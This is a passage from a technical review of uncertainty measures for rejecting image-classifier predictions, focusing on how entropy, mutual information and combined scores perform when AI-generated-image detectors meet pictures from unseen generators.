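The measures hardly differed in selective prediction. Wang and colleagues scored each measure by the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all rejection rates. On Camelyon17 slides from unfamiliar scanners, the Wasserstein distance scored 96.8%, mutual information 96.4% and the entropy difference 96.1%. Mutual information came fifth of the six on all four main selective-prediction tests, ahead of only the entropy difference. The researchers attribute the small gaps partly to the classifiers' high accuracy, which leaves few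 errors to remove.

The published scores also show how much the choice of model matters. In the next table, the second column is the AUROC gap between the best and worst measures, averaged over the models. The last two columns give the gap between the best and worst models for a fixed measure.

| Unfamiliar images | Between measures | Between models, mutual information | Between models, generalized Hartley |
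|---|---|---|---|
| Ships from other collections | 0.034 | 0.222 | 0.188 |
| Corrupted ships | 0.063 | 0.216 | 0.178 |
| House numbers | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Clothing | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.055 |

The model mattered more than the measure in three of the four tests, and much more on ships. Variational inference did badly on ships, which explains a large part of the gap between models there. The other models still differed by 0.103 with mutual information on ships from other collections, three times the gap between measures. On house numbers, the choice of measure mattered at least as much as the model. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the method that produces the members and the measure that summarizes them as largely separate choices. These results suggest that a developer should usually start with the method.

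### Evidence in favour of mutual information

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, conclude that mutual information works best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty, each derived from a different loss. Log loss gives mutual information, squared loss gives label-wise variance, and a loss that counts errors gives the difference between highest probabilities described in the section on CIFAR-10H. The table shows the AUROC for five-network ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

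| Unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Variance | Error-counting measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information also came first in every test with dropout and with a Laplace approximation, including those on classifiers trained on ImageNet and on photographs of food. Some margins were large. With dropout on an ImageNet classifier, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.969 for house numbers, against 0.580 for variance. Ties probably explain the error-counting measure's low scores on CIFAR-10, as on CIFAR-10H.

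In the detection tests, mutual information beat two other measures of disagreement. The tests left out predictive entropy, so these results don't contradict the 2022 experiment. Hofman and colleagues warn that mutual information's advantage may depend on the kind of shift and how the test is built.

Their figures also show how much training affects detection. Like Wang and colleagues, they tested ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.872 in one study and 0.782 in the other. That gap of 0.09 is larger than any gap between the six measures' averages in the four main tests.

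The make-up of a benchmark can matter even more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used benchmark whose "unfamiliar" set included a class the classifier had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) compared mutual information directly with entropy in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*. They trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set. They tested a deep ensemble and their own method, which needs fewer resources. Its members share most of a pretrained network and differ mainly in how strongly they weight the directions already present in the network's layers.

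| Members and signal | AUROC | False positive rate | Mean score, familiar | Mean score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.819 | 56.7% | 0.451 | 1.247 |
| Deep ensemble, mutual information | 0.825 | 57.0% | 0.110 | 0.354 |
| Shared network, entropy | 0.839 | 56.5% | 0.578 | 1.728 |
| Shared network, mutual information | 0.827 | 58.6% | 0.007 | 0.026 |

With the deep ensemble, mutual information had a slightly higher AUROC than entropy but also a slightly higher false positive rate. With the shared network, entropy was better on both measures. The figures come from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance. They give little support to the researchers' conclusion that mutual information is the more informative score for detection, but mutual information was also much closer to entropy here than it was in 2022.

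In the deep ensemble, mean predictive entropy was 0.796 higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and mutual information accounted for only 0.244 of that rise. The rest came from individual members being less certain, as in the ImageNet experiment. In the shared network, mutual information contributed less than 2% of the rise but still separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost as well as entropy did, so a score can rank images well even when its values are small. On familiar images, the deep ensemble's mean mutual information was about sixteen times the shared network's, so the two would need very different thresholds.

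Turkoglu and colleagues also used the scores to withhold predictions on CIFAR-100 photographs of familiar classes. At 80% coverage, 94.2% of the deep ensemble's accepted predictions were correct with maximum probability and 92.4% with mutual information. Mutual information had an advantage of 0.006 in AUROC on unseen classes, but choosing it for that reason would have meant accepting almost a third more errors on familiar ones.

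## Detecting AI-generated images from unseen generators: what entropy and disagreement did

A detector that labels pictures "natural" or "synthetic" has a correct label available even for pictures from a new image generator, whereas a classifier shown objects outside its training classes does not. Detectors still often mislabel pictures from new generators, and *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026) notes that they tend to do so with high confidence.

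In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues tested whether a rejection signal can catch these errors. They trained a ResNet-50 on part of GenImage, a benchmark that pairs ImageNet photographs with synthetic pictures of the same thousand classes. All the synthetic training pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested the network on pictures from five other generators. Four of these, Midjourney, GLIDE, VQDM and BigGAN, are also in GenImage. The fifth, StyleGAN3, makes only faces, so the researchers paired its pictures with real photographs of faces.

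| Source of the synthetic pictures | Accuracy | Synthetic called natural | Natural called synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 99.8% | 19 of 8,000 | 14 of 8,000 |
| Midjourney | 66.0% | 4,061 of 6,000 | 17 of 6,000 |
| GLIDE | 73.6% | 3,153 of 6,000 | 14 of 6,000 |
| VQDM | 57.2% | 5,119 of 6,000 | 21 of 6,000 |
| BigGAN | 56.0% | 5,268 of 6,000 | 15 of 6,000 |
| StyleGAN3 | 45.3% | 1,420 of 1,420 | 0 of 1,178 |

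Across the five new generators, 19,021 of the 19,088 errors were synthetic pictures that the network classified as natural. When the researchers trained a separate network on each generator, each reached at least 98.9% accuracy, so the pictures aren't inherently hard to classify. The errors therefore come from gaps in the original network's training data, which mutual information is supposed to detect.

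### How the researchers set the thresholds

Maximum probability, predictive entropy and mutual information are the three signals that matter here. The last two, which the paper calls "entropy of expected" and "knowledge uncertainty", come from 20 dropout passes. Dropout was active only in the classification head, the small set of layers after the backbone.

For each signal, the researchers tried thresholds across its whole range on the Stable Diffusion test set. They kept the threshold with the highest sum of four rates, the correct-acceptance and error-rejection rates for natural images and the same two rates for synthetic images. A perfect rule scores 400 points, while accepting or rejecting everything scores 200. They then applied each chosen threshold unchanged to images from the other generators.

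The search relied on very few errors. The table of predictions lists 33 and the published rejection rates imply 34, of which 15 were natural photographs. Rejecting one more of those 15 adds 6.7 points to the sum, which offsets the loss from rejecting about 530 correctly classified photographs. One or two unusual images could therefore change a threshold substantially. The Stable Diffusion results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers measured them on the same images they used to choose the thresholds.

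### Entropy rejected most images before any shift

The next table shows the percentages of correct predictions accepted and errors rejected. Youden's index and some of the rates for GLIDE, BigGAN and StyleGAN3 aren't in the paper but are calculated from its published rates.

| Synthetic source | Probability: correct accepted | Errors rejected | Index | Entropy: correct accepted | Errors rejected | Index |
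|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 98.55 | 97.06 | 95.6 | 20.76 | 100.00 | 20.8 |
| Midjourney | 86.23 | 32.99 | 19.2 | 20.65 | 99.36 | 20.0 |
| GLIDE | 88.34 | 29.85 | 18.2 | 17.98 | 99.59 | 17.6 |
| VQDM | 93.85 | 9.36 | 3.2 | 23.75 | 79.88 | 3.6 |
| BigGAN | 91.47 | 18.23 | 9.7 | 23.63 | 99.87 | 23.5 |
| StyleGAN3 | 99.83 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 17.66 | 58.38 | −24.0 |

Entropy and probability are nearly level on Midjourney and VQDM once rejected correct predictions count as well as rejected errors. The index is about 19 for probability and 20 for entropy on Midjourney, and about 3 and 4 on VQDM. Entropy caught 99% of the errors on Midjourney, against 33% for probability. But it rejected 79% of correct predictions even on Stable Diffusion, where the classifier was almost always right, and a rule that strict catches most errors on any data.

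The index does hide one real difference. From the same rates we can work out how many predictions each rule gave and how many of those were wrong:

| Synthetic source | Error rate without rejection | Probability: coverage | Selective risk | Entropy: coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 34.0% | 79.7% | 28.6% | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| GLIDE | 26.4% | 83.5% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.8% |
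| VQDM | 42.8% | 92.5% | 42.0% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| BigGAN | 44.0% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 54.7% | 99.5% | 54.5% | 30.8% | 74.0% |

On Midjourney, GLIDE and BigGAN, the few predictions that the entropy rule accepted were nearly all correct, which random rejection could not have achieved. However, nearly all of them were for correctly classified natural photographs. Of about 1,660 accepted predictions on the Midjourney test, only one was for a synthetic image that the network had correctly identified. The rule accepted correct predictions for roughly a quarter of the natural photographs, but it was useless for detecting synthetic images.

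It also didn't indicate which generators it would fail on. On VQDM, selective risk was still 39%. On StyleGAN3, selective risk was higher than the error rate without any rejection, because the rule accepted 42% of the synthetic faces and only 18% of the real ones. The probability rule was much more lenient, so the table doesn't show whether a stricter probability threshold would have done as well as entropy.

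### Two signals that should have agreed

On Stable Diffusion, the four rates at the best thresholds sum to about 390 points for maximum probability and 242 for entropy. With two classes, these measures rank images identically if they are computed from the same prediction, so their best thresholds should have accepted the same images.

One possible explanation is that the probability comes from an ordinary pass with dropout off, in which case the average of the 20 dropout passes could rank the images differently. Another is that the search may have picked a bad entropy threshold. The published tables don't show which is right, but they do show how much dropout would have had to damage the ranking. If 242 was the best possible score, an entropy threshold that rejected about 1.5% of correct predictions must have caught fewer than a quarter of the errors, while the probability threshold caught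 33 of 34 and rejected about as many correct predictions.

I find a bad threshold more likely, for three reasons.

The vision transformer, another kind of network tested, gave an even stranger result. It classified 97.1% of the Stable Diffusion test set correctly, and its probability threshold scored about 343 points. But its entropy and mutual information thresholds rejected every image, which scores 200. On the five new generators, they rejected at least 99.9% of images. A working threshold search should easily beat 200 with any signal that ranks errors reasonably well.

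Yumlembam and colleagues also made small changes to the Stable Diffusion pictures and photographs, designed to cause errors in the ResNet-50. The entropy rule accepted 100% of the predictions that were still correct on these altered images, up from 21% of correct predictions on the originals. Changes meant to make the right answer less likely would normally reduce acceptance, so the two tests may have used different thresholds.

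Dropout entropy has worked on a similar task. Gardoș (2026), in *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained two networks to separate real from synthetic political images and also used 20 dropout passes. On 600 test images from the same generators as the training data, entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.992 for one network and 1.000 for the other.

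This last piece of evidence is weak because the study's results are inconsistent. With an AUROC of exactly 1, at most one range of confidence could contain both errors and correct predictions, yet Gardoș reports differences in error rate within four ranges for that network.

### Why mutual information behaved like entropy

On the ResNet-50, measuring disagreement with mutual information gave almost no benefit over entropy. Mutual information's Youden's index was 18.2 on Midjourney, 5.0 on VQDM and −25.0 on StyleGAN3, always within about two points of entropy's.

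Average entropy was nearly equal to predictive entropy, so mutual information was close to zero. This is roughly what we should expect in a two-class network when dropout acts only on the head and every pass uses the same backbone features.

It also had little chance of ranking images differently from entropy. Let z be the network's raw score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the probability of "natural". Suppose dropout changes z with a standard deviation σ that is about the same for every image. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so for small σ the variance of the probabilities is about σ²p²(1 − p)². In Toure and Stephens's two-class approximation, mutual information is this variance divided by 2p(1 − p), which gives

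I ≈ σ²p(1 − p)/2.

This expression is largest at p = 0.5 and falls on both sides, just as entropy does, so mutual information and entropy rank the images in the same order. With σ = 0.5, an image at p = 0.9 has a mutual information of about 0.011 nats and one at p = 0.99 has about 0.001, while their entropies are 0.325 and 0.056. In a real network σ varies from image to image, so the two rankings can differ somewhat. They could differ much more with separately trained networks, but the researchers didn't test an ensemble.

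### Among synthetic pictures, the ranking runs backwards

The pooled figures mix natural photographs, which the network nearly always classifies correctly, with synthetic images, which it mostly gets wrong. Among the synthetic images alone, the maximum-probability rule rejected a larger share of correct predictions than of wrong ones on all four new GenImage generators. On BigGAN it rejected 67.76% of the correct predictions and only 18.07% of the wrong ones, an index of −49.7. The pooled index for BigGAN is positive only because most correct predictions are for natural photographs, which the rule rarely rejects.

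The vision transformer also rejected correct predictions more often than wrong ones on BigGAN's pictures (97% against 22%). Entropy on the ResNet-50 rejected almost every synthetic picture from three of these generators, which leaves little to compare between correct and wrong predictions. On VQDM, it also rejected a larger share of correct predictions (99.55%) than of wrong ones (79.80%).

The cause is where the new pictures lie relative to the decision boundary. The network classifies a picture as natural if its raw score is above zero. Pictures from Stable Diffusion mostly score far below zero, but those from BigGAN tend to score higher, and most are above zero. The few BigGAN pictures below zero are mostly just below it, so the network classifies them correctly but with low confidence. Many of the errors are well above zero, where confidence is high. A rule that rejects the pictures closest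 to the boundary therefore rejects about 500 of the 732 correct predictions but only about 950 of the 5,268 errors.

We can check this explanation against the other generators. Assume that the scores of one generator's pictures form a single bell curve, and that the rule rejects every picture within a fixed distance of zero. The share of correct predictions determines where the curve lies, and the share of those that the rule rejects determines how wide the rejected band is. Together they predict the share of errors that the rule should reject:

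| Generator | Correct predictions | Share of them rejected | Errors rejected, predicted | Errors rejected, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 32.3% | 52.4% | 32.1% | 32.8% |
| GLIDE | 47.5% | 33.0% | 30.6% | 29.6% |
| VQDM | 14.7% | 39.6% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| BigGAN | 12.2% | 67.8% | 18.4% | 18.1% |

Every prediction is within about one percentage point of the actual figure, which shows that a group of pictures moving across the boundary is enough to produce the reversal. This doesn't prove that the scores follow a bell curve, because other smooth curves would probably fit too.

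### "Natural" as the class for everything else

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) had already proposed an explanation for why classifiers tend to mislabel new pictures as "natural" rather than as generated. It tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is an older kind of generator than diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. The classifier recognized 63% of pictures from CycleGAN, another GAN, as generated, but only 3% to 5% of those from two diffusion models and the text-to-image generator DALL-E. It still classified about 99% of real photographs correctly.

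They argue that the network learns to detect traces that its training generator leaves in a picture and labels everything else real, which makes "real" what they call a sink class. In the network's features, the ProGAN pictures formed one tight cluster, while diffusion pictures shared another with real photographs. GAN pictures also had a repeating pattern in their fine detail that diffusion pictures and photographs lacked.

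If this is right, the usual hope that unfamiliar images will make a classifier unsure doesn't apply, because to the network a picture without the familiar traces is a typical natural image. Ojha and colleagues trained on a GAN and tested on diffusion models. Yumlembam and colleagues did roughly the reverse, testing on BigGAN and StyleGAN3, and got much the same result. The ResNet-50 called all 1,420 StyleGAN3 faces natural, and the probability rule rejected only 12 of them.

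### A misplaced boundary looks like a ranking failure

Suppose natural photographs score around 8 and five pictures from a new generator score −1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the boundary at 0, the classifier labels only the first picture synthetic. That correct prediction is less certain than three of the four errors because its score is closer to the boundary. Moving the boundary to 5.5 makes all five predictions correct, and the prediction for the picture at −1 becomes the most certain.

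So a rejection signal can suffer ranking failure even though the classifier's scores still separate natural from synthetic images, because the threshold between the two classes is in the wrong place. In this case, moving that threshold can help, but choosing a new rejection threshold doesn't.

The entropy results suggest where a new boundary might work for the ResNet-50. The entropy rule accepted only the most confident predictions. In the Midjourney, GLIDE and BigGAN tests, it accepted 26% to 27% of the natural photographs but less than 0.5% of the synthetic pictures, so the highest "natural" scores still belonged mostly to natural photographs. On VQDM, it accepted 17% of the synthetic pictures, so the scores overlap much more and a new boundary would probably achieve less.

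Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, kept the networks of nine detectors fixed and chose a new boundary for each using 100 images from the new test set. The next table shows accuracy before and after for two detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. CNNSpot is a ResNet-50, and RINE uses features from CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions.

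| Detector | Midjourney | GLIDE | VQDM | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 55.1% → 76.1% | 50.5% → 65.0% | 50.2% → 51.2% | 50.0% → 49.1% |
| RINE | 69.4% → 96.3% | 53.2% → 97.3% | 89.0% → 98.7% | 86.2% → 98.5% |

RINE's accuracy on GLIDE was little better than chance because its threshold was wrong, although its scores separated the two classes almost perfectly. On VQDM and BigGAN, CNNSpot's scores no longer ranked the two classes reliably, so no single threshold helped much. Before the correction, both detectors were close to 50% accuracy on GLIDE, so an operator could not have identified which failure had occurred from accuracy alone.

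These figures required 100 labelled images. Yang and colleagues' version without labels worked nearly as well for RINE (97.6% against 97.9% on average over eight generators) but much less well for another detector, Fusing (80.9% against 90.2%). In its basic form, this version puts the boundary at the average score, which is reasonable if about half the images are synthetic, as in the benchmark. If natural photographs score around 8 and synthetic pictures around 2, the average is 5 when half the images are synthetic. It rises to 7.7 when only 5% are, and many natural photographs would then fall on the wrong side. An operator also needs images from the new generator to make either correction, and may not know that the generator exists.

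The experiments tested accuracy but not rejection. I expect confidence measured from the new boundary to rank RINE's remaining errors much better, but nobody has shown this for entropy or mutual information.

### Disagreement when all the weights vary

Dropout in the head is a weak test of mutual information because the members differ only in the head. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian ResNet-18, whose members differ throughout the network because it draws new weights for each pass. They trained it on real videos and fakes from four face-manipulation methods, then tested it on a fifth method, leaving out each method in turn.

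| Method left out of training | Accuracy on it | Mean predictive entropy | Mean mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.75% | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| Face2Face | 91.25% | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Neural Textures | 70.92% | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| FaceShifter | 46.75% | 0.246 | 0.142 |
| FaceSwap | 18.25% | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Both signals were lowest on the method the network classified most accurately, which is encouraging, but they didn't keep rising as accuracy fell. Mean mutual information was lower on FaceSwap, where more than four in five predictions were wrong, than on Face2Face, where fewer than one in ten were. An operator who relied on average disagreement would therefore have trusted the network more on FaceSwap. The means don't show how well either signal ranked individual errors within a method.

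FakeCatcher, which detects signs of blood flow in the face, classified 83% of the FaceSwap material correctly. It relies on evidence that a face is real, so a fake without familiar traces doesn't automatically pass. On Face2Face, however, it reached only 70%, 21 points below the ResNet-18.

Another way to avoid the sink class is to use a model that was not trained to distinguish real images from synthetic ones. Ojha and colleagues compared each image's CLIP features with those of known real and synthetic images and gave it the label of the closest match. On images from unseen diffusion models and DALL-E, this raised accuracy by 25.9 percentage points over the earlier detector.

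*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* uses a model trained on natural images and treats high epistemic uncertainty as evidence that an image is synthetic. Yumlembam and colleagues describe a method of this kind that makes small random changes to the weights of a large pretrained vision model. The features of natural images stay fairly stable under these changes, while those of generated images move more. Disagreement may therefore help identify synthetic images, even though it failed as a rejection signal for the ResNet-50, whose training led it to classify unfamiliar images as natural.

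## Combining several measures into one score

On pictures from new generators, maximum probability failed to reject most errors, while entropy and mutual information rejected most predictions, correct or not. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam and colleagues added six measures into one rejection signal, hoping that they would make up for one another's weaknesses. Two of them, predictive entropy and mutual information, come from the 20 dropout passes. Three come from Fisher information, and the last is the variance of a Gaussian process.

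### Fisher information with equal label weights

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's log-probabilities are to small changes in its parameters. For one image, it is the squared gradient of each possible label's log-probability, averaged over the labels with the model's predicted probabilities as weights. Yumlembam and colleagues used only the parameters of the classification head and kept one squared gradient per parameter.

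They also weighted the two labels equally, and this changes what the quantity measures. Let z be the network's raw score and s the probability it gives to "natural". If y is 1 for natural and 0 for synthetic, the squared gradient for parameter θ_k is (s − y)²(∂z/∂θ_k)². Weighting the labels by the model's own probabilities gives the true Fisher information:

s(1 − s)² + (1 − s)s² = s(1 − s), times (∂z/∂θ_k)².

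Weighting each label by one half gives

½(1 − s)² + ½s² = ½ − s(1 − s), times (∂z/∂θ_k)².

| Probability s | True Fisher factor | Factor with equal weights | Reciprocal of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 4.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.410 | 2.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 2.04 |

The paper's version of Fisher information is largest for confident predictions, whereas true Fisher information is near zero for them. The researchers interpret a low value as a sign that an image doesn't fit the training data, so they use the reciprocal as the uncertainty score. With true Fisher information, this score would reject the most confident predictions first. If the gradients of z were equally large for every image, the paper's score would rank images exactly as maximum probability does.

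The total Fisher information is the sum of the values for all parameters, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. On the ResNet-50, both gave rates within 2.5 percentage points of those from maximum probability for every new generator. The rates differed more on the vision transformer, so the size of the gradients matters too.

Fisher entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over the parameters. Dividing by the total cancels the factor ½ − s(1 − s), so this measure doesn't depend directly on the predicted probability.

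### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function assigns a raw score to each image's feature vector, and a kernel sets how closely the scores of two images should agree:

k(a, b) = σ² exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2l²)).

Images with similar features should have similar scores, and the length scale l sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. After training, the process gives each new image a mean score and a variance. With only one training image, whose score is known, the variance at distance d from it would be σ²(1 − exp(−d²/l²)). This is 22% of the maximum at d = l/2, 63% at d = l and 98% at d = 2l. Beyond that the variance barely changes, so it can't be used to tell an unusual image from a very unusual one.

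An exact calculation would be too slow for a large training set, so the researchers summarized the set with 1,000 learned points, 500 per class. They trained the feature extractor together with the kernel.

Variance can be high even when the predicted probability is close to 1, so it could plausibly complement the other measures. But it still depends on the features, so a synthetic face with the features of a typical photograph lies close to the training data and gets a low variance. On StyleGAN3, the variance rule rejected only 12.6% of the faces that the ResNet-50 classified as natural.

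### The weighted sum and the search for its weights

The six measures have different units, so Yumlembam and colleagues standardized each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The combined score is

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆,

and the rule rejects a prediction when u exceeds a threshold τ. The paper doesn't state whether the means and standard deviations stayed fixed on new data. They probably did, because the rule rejected 31% to 33% of the natural photographs in all five GenImage test sets, despite large changes in the synthetic pictures.

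The researchers chose the weights and threshold together by particle swarm optimization, using Stable Diffusion data. Each particle is a list of seven numbers, six weights and a threshold. The search moves many particles at once:

v ← ωv + φ_p r_p(own best − p) + φ_g r_g(swarm's best − p), then p ← p + v.

Here p is the particle's position, v is its velocity, and r_p and r_g are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each particle keeps some of its momentum while being pulled towards the best position it has found and the best that any particle has found. The method needs no gradients, which suits this problem because a small change in a weight usually changes no decision.

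The combined score was tuned on the same objective as the single measures, a sum of four rates. Total Fisher information and Gaussian-process variance had the largest weights on the ResNet-50.

### Results on the ResNet-50

The table compares the combined score with Gaussian-process variance alone. The indices are calculated from the published rates.

| Synthetic source | Combined: correct accepted | Errors rejected | Index | Variance: correct accepted | Errors rejected | Index |
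|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 66.93 | 100.00 | 66.9 | 97.04 | 97.06 | 94.1 |
| Midjourney | 51.89 | 87.42 | 39.3 | 80.54 | 40.50 | 21.0 |
| GLIDE | 49.41 | 87.90 | 37.3 | 85.52 | 42.01 | 27.5 |
| VQDM | 61.62 | 54.51 | 16.1 | 89.91 | 18.79 | 8.7 |
| BigGAN | 61.40 | 92.67 | 54.1 | 88.50 | 25.59 | 14.1 |
| StyleGAN3 | 85.48 | 29.08 | 14.6 | 99.32 | 12.61 | 11.9 |

The paper's main result is that the combined score rejects about 70% of errors on unseen generators. This is the mean of five figures between 29% and 93%, so it's a poor guide to how well the score would work on another generator.

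The combined score has the higher index on all five new generators, but it is also much stricter, and a stricter threshold could have raised the variance rule's index too. To compare the rankings, we can assume that each signal's values follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for correct predictions and one for errors. If the rule accepts a share c of correct predictions and rejects a share e of errors, the signal's AUROC is Φ([Φ⁻¹(c) + Φ⁻¹(e)]/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

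| Synthetic source | Error rate without rejection | Combined: coverage | Selective risk | Estimated AUROC, combined | Estimated AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 34.0% | 38.5% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GLIDE | 26.4% | 39.6% | 8.1% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| VQDM | 42.8% | 54.7% | 35.6% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| BigGAN | 44.0% | 37.6% | 8.6% | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| StyleGAN3 | 54.7% | 77.5% | 50.0% | 0.64 | 0.83 |

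These estimates are rough, especially on StyleGAN3, where the variance rule rejected only eight correct predictions. They suggest that combining the measures improved the ranking substantially on BigGAN and Midjourney and somewhat on GLIDE. On VQDM, the combined score's higher index seems to come only from its stricter threshold.

Most of the accepted correct predictions were for natural photographs, as with the single measures. The combined rule accepted only seven of the 732 BigGAN pictures that the network correctly identified as synthetic. Among synthetic pictures alone, it rejected a larger share of correct predictions than of errors for all four new GenImage generators. The rule mostly detects unfamiliar pictures, and the network misclassified most of the unfamiliar pictures in this test.

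An operator could therefore treat every rejected picture as synthetic. That would raise accuracy from 56.0% to 81.1% on BigGAN and from 66.0% to 79.5% on Midjourney. But accuracy on Stable Diffusion would fall from 99.8% to 83.7%, because the operator would label almost a third of the natural photographs as synthetic.

### The search missed better rules on familiar data

The combined score's result on Stable Diffusion is odd because its four rates add up to 334 points, compared with 387 for Gaussian-process variance and 391 for the Frobenius norm. A weighted sum can reproduce any single measure by setting the other five weights to zero, so a successful search over the same images should have reached at least 391. The researchers' limits on the weights may have ruled this out, but they don't report those limits.

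The rule that did well on new generators was a poor solution to the problem the researchers had set. It rejected a third of correct predictions on familiar data, and this strictness happened to help when errors became common. A better search might have found a more lenient rule that caught far fewer errors on the new generators.

The search worked for the vision transformer, where the combined score reached 365 points on Stable Diffusion, against 358 for variance, the best single measure. The transformer made 466 errors on that set, compared with 33 for the ResNet-50, which gave the search more errors to use. The table gives Youden's index for each signal.

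| Synthetic source | Maximum probability | Gaussian-process variance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 71.8 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Midjourney | 19.5 | 31.6 | 27.3 |
| GLIDE | 18.7 | 29.1 | 25.1 |
| VQDM | 6.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| BigGAN | 6.9 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

Variance alone was better than the combined score on all five new generators, by 1.8 to 4.3 points. On BigGAN and StyleGAN3, even maximum probability was slightly better than the combined score. The weights that were best on familiar pictures weren't the best on any unfamiliar set.

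### Adversarial images

Yumlembam and colleagues also tested the combined score on their adversarial images, which were altered to fool the ResNet-50. On average over two kinds of attack and several strengths, it rejected about 61% of the resulting errors and accepted 92% of correct predictions. Gaussian-process variance rejected about 80% of the errors and accepted 84% of correct predictions, so its index was higher, at about 65, compared with 54 for the combined score.

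The combined rule accepted only 67% of correct predictions on the original images, so its thresholds, like the entropy threshold, may have differed from those in the main test.

The attacks targeted the classifier, not the rejection rule. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested both attacks on the classifier alone and attacks that also tried to evade rejection. It used a different signal, which measures how much a prediction changes when the image is slightly altered, for example by rotation, blurring or brightening. For weak attacks not designed to evade the signal, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for maximum probability. An attacker who knew about the signal could evade it, but then changed the classifier's answer much less often.

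### ShiftGuard: adding feature distance to confidence

Gogulapati tested a simpler combination in the ShiftGuard study, whose entropy results served as the example at the start of this report. The added signal was the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. After standardizing each of the 512 features, the distance is

d = √[(1/512) Σ_j (u_j − c_j)²],

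where u is the image's feature vector and c is the average for correctly classified images of the predicted class.

Gogulapati fitted two logistic regressions to estimate the probability of error, using 1,000 images that were separate from the training, calibration and test images. One regression used maximum probability and entropy, and the other also used distance.

The last two columns below show coverage on the test set at a 5% error target, with thresholds set on 250 or 1,000 calibration images.

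| Signal | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted | Coverage, 250 images | Coverage, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | 62.0% |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none | 80.6% |

Adding entropy to maximum probability made almost no difference because the two ranked the test images nearly identically. Adding distance made the ranking clearly worse. Meeting the target with the required statistical confidence took at least 171 accepted calibration images with no errors. The confidence signals narrowly met this requirement, with 178 of the 250 calibration images. Neither signal that used distance met it, so a system using either one would have withheld every prediction.

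Errors lay farther from their class average than correct predictions did (0.714 against 0.558), so distance was somewhat informative. Gogulapati suggests the regression made poor use of it because it was fitted to estimate probabilities, not to rank images. Most images have a maximum probability very close to 1, and the differences among them are tiny after standardization.

If two images have maximum probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99, each with the remainder on one other class, the second prediction is, at face value, a hundred times as likely to be wrong. Yet with the published coefficients, the regression ranks the first as riskier if its distance is just over 0.10 larger, about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Ordinary variation in distance can therefore reorder the most confident predictions, where the combined signal did worst. At 90% coverage, it accepted 286 errors, almost the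 same as entropy's 281.

Despite its worse ranking, the three-signal regression was slightly better calibrated than the two-signal one, with a calibration error of 0.019 against 0.026.

ShiftGuard has been tested only on unshifted CIFAR-10 photographs, with one network from one training run. Its distance measure might be more useful on damaged or unfamiliar images, but the study didn't include any. The measure is also a simple one that ignores correlations between features.

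### When a second signal helps

Combining two signals helps most when they fail on different images. Suppose two signals have normally distributed values with equal variance, and each has an AUROC of 0.80. Their sum has an AUROC of 0.88 if they are uncorrelated among correct predictions and among errors, but only 0.81 if their correlation within each group is 0.9. Adding two such signals multiplies the separation between errors and correct predictions by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation.

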